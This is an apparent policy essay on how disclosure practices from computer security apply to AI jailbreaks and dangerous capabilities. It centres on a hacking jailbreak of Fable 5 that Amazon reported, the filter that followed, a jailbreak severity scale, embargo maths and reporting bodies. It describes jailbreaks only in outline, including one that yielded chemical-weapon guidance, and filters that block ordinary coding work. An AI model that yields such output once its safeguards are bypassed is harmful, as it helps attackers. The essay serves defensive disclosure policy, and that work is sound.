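The order also took the models away from people who were using them for defence. According to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5, and Al Carns, a British MP, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5.

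### The new filter and its cost

Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

The filter is a mitigation because it leaves the model's skill in place. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of getting through, would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance is probably lower, because a filter that has blocked a request once will probably block it again, and 100 suspicious requests might attract attention. Anthropic also says that the information that gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. A larger uncertainty is how well the filter works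 against other techniques, since the 99% figure applies only to Amazon's.

Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department's own experts thought well of the original safeguards, which makes its order harder to justify. But this account comes from Anthropic, which benefited from the result.

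The new filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic published how often the filter stops Amazon's technique but not how often it interrupts ordinary work, so customers can't judge whether the added protection justifies the interruptions. When the filter blocks a request, Fable notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

Moussouris had warned that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defenders. After the relaunch, she argued in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the model had become worse for defenders, because coding and debugging are much of their daily work. Attackers can use foreign or open-weight models without such filters. Most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, so they have to work with the interruptions.

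She was right about the drawback, although the 99% figure shows that Anthropic could block this technique. The Spectre mitigations had a similar drawback, since they slowed some computers that were hardly at risk. Owners of those computers could at least decide whether to install the updates, whereas Fable customers cannot turn the filter off.

Anthropic made the same choice in biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company expected the filters to block many legitimate questions and accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic.

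### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute in June was hard to settle partly because there was no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was. After the relaunch, Anthropic published a draft of a scale it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to rate the severity of hacking-related jailbreaks.

Anthropic divided computer security work into four categories. Fable's filters are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or attacking DNS resolvers, and high-risk work that professionals also do, such as developing exploits or testing SS7 networks. They allow some low-risk work, such as finding flaws that other models can already find, but block much of it as a safety margin. The last category, benign use, includes fixing simple or already identified flaws. Amazon's request closely resembled this benign work, which helps explain why blocking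 it also affects ordinary programming.

The scale itself is called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) and runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informational, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak gets a score on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
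- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The sum of these scores determines the provisional level, but a jailbreak with zero capability gain is CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Reviewers can raise the provisional level but not lower it. One reason to raise it is that the developer has no near-term mitigation, so the scale accounts for flaws that are hard to patch.

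Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had used a jailbroken model to discover the flaw at that time, the jailbreak would have been serious, because Anthropic assumes that no other tool could then have found it. If someone used the same jailbreak to find Log4Shell today, it would be CJS-0 even though the model would be doing the same thing, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

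Amazon's bypass would probably also be rated CJS-0. It was easy to discover and use, but Anthropic said weaker models could do the same things, which would make the capability gain zero. A government that accepted the scale and Anthropic's tests would have had no reason to act.

This way of measuring risk would make little sense for a processor, because an owner whose chip leaks passwords is no safer if other brands leak them too. It fits AI models better, since an attacker can choose whichever model is easiest to misuse. However, the baseline rises with each new release. Once several developers' models can find a kind of flaw, a jailbreak that exposes this skill in any one of them adds little risk by this measure, even if attackers are doing great damage with all of them.

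A technique gets a discoverability score of zero if a trusted finder keeps it confidential, so a jailbreak can seem less severe during an embargo than after publication. The DNS and Spectre cases suggest that this is risky, because outsiders worked out both flaws while the details were still secret.

Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a service companies use to receive reports from outside security researchers. Anyone who finds a possible hacking jailbreak in Fable 5 can submit it there. The company said it was setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock, and promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe class. Someone in Amazon's position now has an obvious place to send a report, though they could still contact the White House as well.

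In November the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, took up the idea of a common scale and proposed one modelled on CVSS, the usual scoring system for software flaws. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's four.

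### Promises to the government, and the next release

Anthropic also made several commitments to the US government when the controls ended. Before it releases a model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, it will give designated agencies early access to the model and its safeguards, and Anthropic staff will help them run tests. If it discovers a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will investigate, notify the appropriate agencies, and let them test the new safeguards. It will also share its reports on attackers with the government before publishing them, and provide computing power for government research.

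These promises go well beyond what the chip makers did in 2017, but they are still voluntary and rather vague. Anthropic promised to act "quickly" but set no deadline, and it did not define which jailbreaks count as significant. The severity scale could be used to define this if Anthropic and the government agreed on a threshold. The promises also cover only the US government, although Fable has users around the world and the UK's AI Security Institute helped test its safeguards before launch.

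In its next release, on 9 November, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are again the same model with different safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards for computer security and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. This partly addresses Moussouris's complaint, because a defender whom Fable's filters keep interrupting can apply for the version with fewer filters, but Anthropic still decides who gets it.

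## Which disclosure practices carry over to AI capabilities

Someone who finds a danger in an AI model has usually found either a jailbreak or a capability. The developer of a hosted model can often block a jailbreak with a better filter, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The capability that the jailbreak exposes has no complete fix, and other developers may soon train it into their own models. Most disclosure practices from computer security suit jailbreaks with modest changes, but several work badly for capabilities because they depend on keeping the problem secret until a fix is ready.

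| Practice | For a jailbreak | For the capability itself |
|---|---|---|
| Telling first those who can mitigate | Carries over | Carries over, but defenders need access to the model as well as a warning |
| An embargo with a fixed end | Carries over, if the method stays private afterwards | Works only as a short head start |
| Announcing the effect and withholding the method | Weak, because searching is cheap | Works until another developer catches up |
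| Early notice to government | Useful in severe cases | Carries over, if the government passes the warning on |
| A neutral coordinator | Carries over, but lacks staff | Nobody does this job yet |
| Publishing mitigations with their cost and residual risk | Carries over | Carries over |
| Repeated outside testing | Carries over, if developers permit it | Carries over |
| Repair in the next generation | Partly works | Mostly fails |
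| Regulation where nobody owns the fix | Seldom needed for hosted models | Carries over where an attacker needs a supplier |

### Telling defenders first

The DNS organisers first told the developers of DNS software, because they could patch it. The Radboud researchers told the Dutch government before NXP, because the government could guard its doors while NXP had no way to repair the cards. For a dangerous AI capability, the people who can reduce the harm are mostly the owners of whatever an attacker would use the model against.

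*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reporting scheme based on this idea, designed after interviews with 66 experts. Anyone who finds evidence of a dangerous capability reports it to the model's developer and to a coordinator, ideally inside the US government. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the serious ones to "defenders", who include government agencies, AI companies and cloud providers. In one invented example, a developer discovers before release that a model is good at hacking, and the developer and the government use it to protect critical infrastructure. Project Glasswing did much the same two years later, except that Anthropic chose most of the defenders itself.

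A warning is enough for a DNS vendor, which knows what code to change. A hospital told that a model can find unknown flaws still doesn't know which of its systems contain them. It needs the model's findings or the model itself. Access to either is harder to give out than a warning, because it is worth money and the recipient could misuse it.

Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, published a proposal for making these choices by public rules. Its authors, who all work at the American telecommunications company Comcast, argue that a developer choosing partners in private will overlook parts of the country's infrastructure, because no single company knows what hardware and software every sector uses. Private selection can also give the chosen companies an advantage over competitors. The authors want public answers to five questions: who is eligible, what recipients must do in return, in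 what order they get access, who coordinates, and who sets and enforces the rules.

Comcast has an interest in public rules for early access, since it would probably qualify under them. But the Spectre embargo supports the case for such rules, because each chip maker mostly told its own business partners and nobody told Debian. Public rules might have helped less with Glasswing, where the US government and Anthropic fell out over a telecommunications company suspected of ties to China. A published standard would not have established whether the suspicion was true.

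The proposal also fits large organisations better than volunteers. A maintainer of a small open-source library may not have the time to use a powerful model or the money to run it, and would find a tested patch more useful than access to the model. Aspen Digital does recognise that faster discovery brings forward the cost of repairs, and suggests that governments may have to help pay.

### How long can the secret last?

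Suppose, purely for illustration, that every organisation told a secret has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in any month, independently of the others. The chance that the secret survives for t months among n organisations is then

0.999^(n × t).

After six months, this is about 94% with 10 organisations and 55% with 100.

Nobody knows the real leak rate. About 150 vendors kept the DNS flaw secret for up to 111 days. Even if all of them had known from the first day, the formula would give them a 58% chance of success at a leak rate of 0.1%, so the outcome fits that rate but also a much lower one. Leaks aren't really independent either, because one break-in can expose many organisations' reports if they are kept in the same database.

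Someone outside the embargo may also find the same thing. For an AI capability, this usually means that another developer trains a model that has it, which requires no leak. Suppose the chance of this is 10% a month. The average wait would then be ten months, which is in line with the lag of six to twelve months that researchers reported in 2025 between hosted and open-weight models. A secret survives only if nobody leaks it and nobody else gets there:

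| Length of embargo | 10 organisations, leaks only | 100 organisations, leaks only | 10 organisations, with rediscovery | 100 organisations, with rediscovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 99% | 90% | 89% | 81% |
| Six months | 94% | 55% | 50% | 29% |

With these numbers, telling 100 organisations for one month is much safer than telling 10 for six months. Keeping the group small hardly helps if a rival is likely to train the same capability anyway. This supports Manion's conclusion after Spectre that embargoes involving many parties should be short, and is also a reason to include more defenders.

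However, a month may not be long enough to repair much, and even the nine weeks that Glasswing's partners had were probably too short. An embargo on a capability can therefore only give defenders a head start, and they will still be making repairs when it ends.

AI has also made it harder to keep ordinary software flaws secret. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026), a coordinator for several large open-source projects, wrote that a flood of reports was causing more accidental embargo breaks. Developers were using public AI services to help write fixes, even though they had promised to keep the reports private. Stanley considered publishing some reports as soon as they arrived, when other people were probably finding the same bugs with the same model.

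Colleagues gave Stanley three reasons to keep the embargoes. Some business licences for AI services promise that the model won't learn from what a customer types, or won't reveal it to other customers, though Stanley was not sure the companies would keep these promises. What users typed into a public AI service also took about six months to get into a new model, twice as long as the projects' maximum embargo of 90 days. And these services were slow and expensive to run, so saying that anyone could find a bug with them was like saying that anyone could find any bug with enough time and money. This last reason will weaken if models become cheaper to run. Stanley decided to keep using embargoes, but only where necessary.

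### Withholding the method

Kaminsky announced what the DNS attack could do but hid how it worked, and an outsider guessed the method in 13 days. In 2026 Google tried a more sophisticated version of this approach with a result about elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and many other systems. A large enough quantum computer could break this cryptography. The size needed depends partly on the efficiency of the circuit, the sequence of operations the computer performs.

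On 31 March, Babbush and Neven (2026) announced in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that Google had designed circuits that cut the number of physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, needed to break a key by a factor of about 20. A future machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a key in a few minutes. After consulting the US government, Google withheld the circuits and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check a claim without learning the secret behind it. The proof shows that a program ran the hidden circuit on 9,024 random inputs, confirmed its answers and counted its operations.

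This was a good answer to Bejtlich's 2008 complaint that advisers could not tell their executives to "trust Dan". But the readers of Google's proof had to trust Google's program. In April the security company Trail of Bits used bugs in that program to forge a proof for a circuit that supposedly used fewer qubits than Google's and none of the most resource-intensive operations, called Toffoli gates. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) notes that Google has since patched the program and that Google's scientific claims are unaffected.

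The secret lasted 63 days. On 2 June, André Schrottenloher of the French institute Inria published circuits that were about as good. One used 1,192 error-corrected qubits, compared with 1,175 for Google's most compact circuit, and about 11% fewer Toffoli gates. According to PostQuantum's *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026), Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who designed the originals, explained that the main technique was already in a paper the team had published the previous October. Gidney also thought that the secrecy had drawn attention to the problem and that knowing a solution exists can remove the hardest part of finding one, and concluded that "we should just publish openly."

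The secrecy probably did no harm, but it also gave almost no protection, since nobody had a quantum computer that could run the circuits. The complete fix is to move to cryptography that resists quantum computers. Google's own target for that move is 2029, so a secret that lasts two months covers very little of the time needed.

How long a method stays hidden depends mostly on how much effort it takes to find. Flake needed a few evenings with a textbook on DNS, and Schrottenloher needed two months and a specialist's knowledge. Matching Mythos Preview takes far more, because it requires training a comparable model. Other developers still learned from Anthropic's announcement what was achievable, but they were presumably already trying to improve their models' coding and reasoning.

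Jailbreaks are much easier to find, because anyone with an account can try different wordings. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) mention that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful request, in two of four leading models. Combining simple, public techniques was enough to find them. If someone announced that a particular model had an unfixed jailbreak, many people would therefore look for one, and some would succeed. The developer of a hosted model can usually avoid this by changing the filter before the announcement, which a chip maker cannot do.

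### Confidentiality agreements

Developers can only fix a jailbreak quickly if the person who finds it can report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that, among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic had a definite way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI evidence of a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance for building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

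OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports of jailbreaks related to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons through programmes that require a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's programme forbids participants to discuss even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent. It is unclear whether someone who signs such an agreement may tell a second developer whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer programme, for jailbreaks related to hacking in Fable 5, is more open, although it doesn't pay. Participants sign no confidentiality agreement, can report the same technique to other companies, and can publish after agreeing a date with Anthropic.

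Researchers have refused or regretted such restrictions before. Jacobs would not sign NXP's agreement because it might have prevented him from speaking to parliament. The Amsterdam researchers who kept quiet about Intel's incomplete MDS patch found that their silence helped maintain a false public impression. A permanent agreement creates the same problem for jailbreaks, because the developer can claim a model is safe while the people who know otherwise have promised to stay silent.

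Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that confidentiality agreements should still cover the full prompts and harmful outputs, but that finders could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the jailbreak or an agreed period had passed. Under their proposal, finders could also tell governments and other affected developers during the embargo. This adapts the software deadline sensibly. When CERT/CC publishes an unpatched software flaw after 45 days, owners can at least disconnect the affected product. With a weapons jailbreak, only the developer can change the filter, so publishing the exact wording would mainly help people who want to use it. When the deadline passes, the public should learn that the jailbreak exists, how serious it is and that the developer has not fixed it, but the prompt should stay private.

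Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool because fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic had a new classifier for Fable 5 ready in less than three weeks, and that speed supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave. But the classifier also blocked more harmless requests, so Google may also be right that a good fix takes longer.

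Fear of lawsuits may partly explain why some AI developers don't respond to reports of risks. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that developers might hesitate to document a risk because the record could help someone prove negligence. If so, better reporting forms alone won't get developers to respond. A rule that held them liable for ignoring a credible report would give them a reason to read it.

### A coordinator for AI

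In March 2025, 34 authors, including researchers at Stanford and MIT, proposed a body to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel explain that a weakness in one model is often present in others, yet finders tend to tell only one developer. Under the proposal, finders would send a standard report to a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass it to everyone affected and set a publication date. Developers would also promise not to take legal action against researchers who followed published rules.

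Such a promise would have protected the Radboud group from NXP, but it might not have helped the Megamos researchers. They notified the chip's maker nine months ahead, but Volkswagen, one of the maker's customers, sued them. Similarly, an AI developer's promise would not bind companies that build products on its model. The centre could also extend its publication dates when developers needed more time. If a weakness had no complete fix, a developer could keep asking for extensions, as a chip maker could under CERT/CC's policy for "hard changes".

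Some of the same people have since built the reporting system. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. One form had 53 fields, while another had seven and left out details developers need, such as whether the finder used the model through its website or through another company's product. The FLARE-AI form requires six fields and shows further questions only where relevant.

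*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes a system that lets a finder send one report to several developers, coordinators and databases. When it was released on 1 July 2026, the system was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. It can send reports to VINCE, the online platform that CERT/CC uses for its cases. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC's experts review each report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and the companies that use their models. They can also publish a notice and assign a CVE identifier.

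This would work well for a jailbreak that affects several companies' models, since there are far fewer leading AI developers than the roughly 150 DNS vendors CERT/CC found in 2008. Open-weight models would be harder, because every company that runs its own copy has to add its own filter, and nobody has a full list of those companies. FLARE-AI would have made less difference to the Fable 5 dispute, because Amazon already knew how to reach both Anthropic and the White House. The two sides argued about how serious the bypass was and how quickly Anthropic had to act, and a reporting form does not settle those questions.

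FLARE-AI also accepts reports of hazards, which it defines as conditions that may lead to an incident, so a finder could use it to report a dangerous capability. It is less clear what CERT/CC would do next. Its experts know how to reach software vendors, but if a model helps people make pathogens, someone needs to warn laboratories and health agencies.

CERT/CC may also have too few people. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that also receives reports through VINCE. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026) that CERT/CC lacked the funding for enough analysts to run a programme of this size. She added that a central store of unpatched flaws would be a "juicy target" for hackers. Stamos thought the government should restore CISA's staff and its relationships with infrastructure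 operators instead of creating something new.

Moussouris did see value in a clearinghouse that checked reports before volunteers had to read them, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected. That would reduce the flood Stanley described. But it is unclear how neutral Gold Eagle can be as a coordinator. The Treasury leads it in consultation with the NSA, which once spied on phone companies to find weaknesses it could exploit. A foreign vendor might reasonably prefer to report a flaw elsewhere.

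Finders now have one more reporting portal to keep track of. CISA scheduled its own platform, VINCE-NT, to open on 17 September 2026. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, users can still contact CERT/CC through the old portal, but reports meant for CISA must go through the new one after 17 November.

### Costs, testing and successors

CERT/CC told DNS operators in 2008 that the patches could not completely prevent attacks. Memory makers, by contrast, sold modules as free of Rowhammer, and some processor makers then left out their own protections. An AI developer's customers need to know how often a filter fails and how often it blocks legitimate work, just as server owners needed to know how much the Spectre patches would slow their machines.

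A model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time, so Longpre and Appel recommend that a flaw report include how often the harmful output appears. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a neutral body to publish the number and severity of jailbreaks for each model, and how long the developer took to fix them. These figures would be more useful with the rate of wrongly blocked requests, because a developer could otherwise improve its figures by blocking almost everything.

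All 42 DDR4 modules in the TRRespass study resisted the older Rowhammer attacks, but 13 of them failed once the researchers had a better attack. A model that resists every known jailbreak this month may also fail next month without having changed. A hosted model's filters can change at any time too, so a good test result may no longer apply. Outside testers therefore have to repeat their tests, and they need permission because most developers' terms forbid attempts to get harmful answers.

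Testers need more than permission. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release. In its experience, developers listen but dispute how severe the findings are and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards. Intel similarly decided that TONTOU needed no new mitigation, but the TONTOU researchers could publish their measurements and let customers judge. A tester bound by a confidentiality agreement can't do that. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest letting an independent expert hear appeals against a developer's severity rating, and requiring the developer's leadership to approve any decision to overrule the expert.

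Fixing a flaw in the next generation of products is the practice that carries over least well to AI capabilities. Once memory makers introduce a sound protection, the share of vulnerable computers should fall as people replace old machines, but the number of AI models with a given capability tends to rise. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues point out that better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost of matching an earlier leading model, so more developers can afford to do it. One company leaving a capability out of its next model doesn't reverse this trend.

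It may still be worth doing for knowledge that few customers want, such as how to make a pathogen more infectious, and it would delay the spread of that knowledge if the other leading developers did the same. But a new model that is better at programming will usually be better at hacking too, even if it is harder to jailbreak.

### What the law requires

No chip maker told US-CERT about Spectre before the public heard of it. American AI developers now have a formal way to warn the federal government, but no federal duty to use it. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instructs the NSA's director to use classified tests to decide which models have hacking abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to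 such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with the government.

Thirty days is six times the notice that Microsoft's programme gave qualified governments before Spectre. But the arrangement is voluntary, and this part of the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing of models. The arrangement also covers only hacking, so it gives developers no particular place to report a model that is dangerous in biology. The order's clearinghouse, which became Gold Eagle, handles software flaws and their patches, not dangerous capabilities. It coordinates repairs but does not direct companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

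Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5. Its agencies still had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. Developers learned that cooperating before release would not necessarily protect them afterwards. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to make safety standards and independent testing mandatory (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

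California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, to summarise their assessment of those risks. They must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law's definition mostly covers events that have already hurt someone, along with some cases where a model deceives its developer, so it would usually exclude a jailbreak that nobody has yet used to cause harm.

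The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model reaches the threshold for "systemic risk". Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing a code of practice published in July 2025. Signatories promise to give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards by the time of release. They also promise a first report on a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights.

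Europe comes closest to requiring early notice of a capability, because its reports on risk are due even if no one has been hurt. Neither law requires a developer to give potential targets time to prepare, so a hospital or software project could still learn of a capability on the same day as the public, even if the developer has met every deadline.

### What a notified government can do

The Dutch government could not repair the MIFARE cards, but it had guards compare faces with photographs. A government that learns of a dangerous AI capability can likewise start by protecting potential targets. Executive Order 14409 directed CISA to issue binding instructions to protect civilian agencies' computers, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. These measures are useful no matter which developer's model an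 attacker uses.

Among the other responses O'Brien, Ee and colleagues list, a government can order tests of models trained on a similar scale to learn whether the capability is already widespread. These tests should come early, because restricting one company's model achieves little if five others have the same capability. The Commerce Department's restrictions on Fable 5 would have been easier to defend if officials had first published a comparison with similar models.

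If only one or two developers have the capability, the government can require them to protect the weights better against theft, and ask them to limit who uses the model or to pause its release. Cloud companies can refuse to run the model, and export controls can keep it from foreign users. But export controls also affect allies. British hospitals, for example, lost access to Fable 5. The Dutch government notified friendly agencies abroad during the first weekend, and the 2024 proposal similarly recommends warning trusted governments so that they can prepare.

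Early notice does little good if the first agency to receive it doesn't pass it on. CISA kept its report on telephone networks from the public for four years, although the attacks had been known since 2008. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues found that for some newer risks, such as models that act on their own or deceive people, no US agency was clearly responsible. They want the president or Congress to name a lead agency for each kind of risk in advance. Naming a lead agency would not by itself have made CISA publish its report, so a deadline for passing warnings on to potential targets would also help.

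The proposal acknowledges that these measures work only if malicious people don't yet know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. Once someone publishes the weights of a capable model, neither condition holds for long. Cloud companies can still refuse to run the model, but an attacker with enough hardware can run it without them.

Regulation can still work if the attacker needs something besides the model. Ofcom could not repair SS7, but it could stop British operators from renting out the addresses that attackers used. For biological weapons, the nearest equivalent is DNA synthesis. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues suggest that governments ask or compel companies that sell custom DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, including new ones that do not resemble a known pathogen. As with Ofcom's ban, a buyer could look for a supplier in a country without the rule. Hacking has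 no comparable supplier to regulate, because an attacker with a downloaded model needs little more than a computer and an internet connection. The remaining defence against hacking is to repair the software before someone attacks it.
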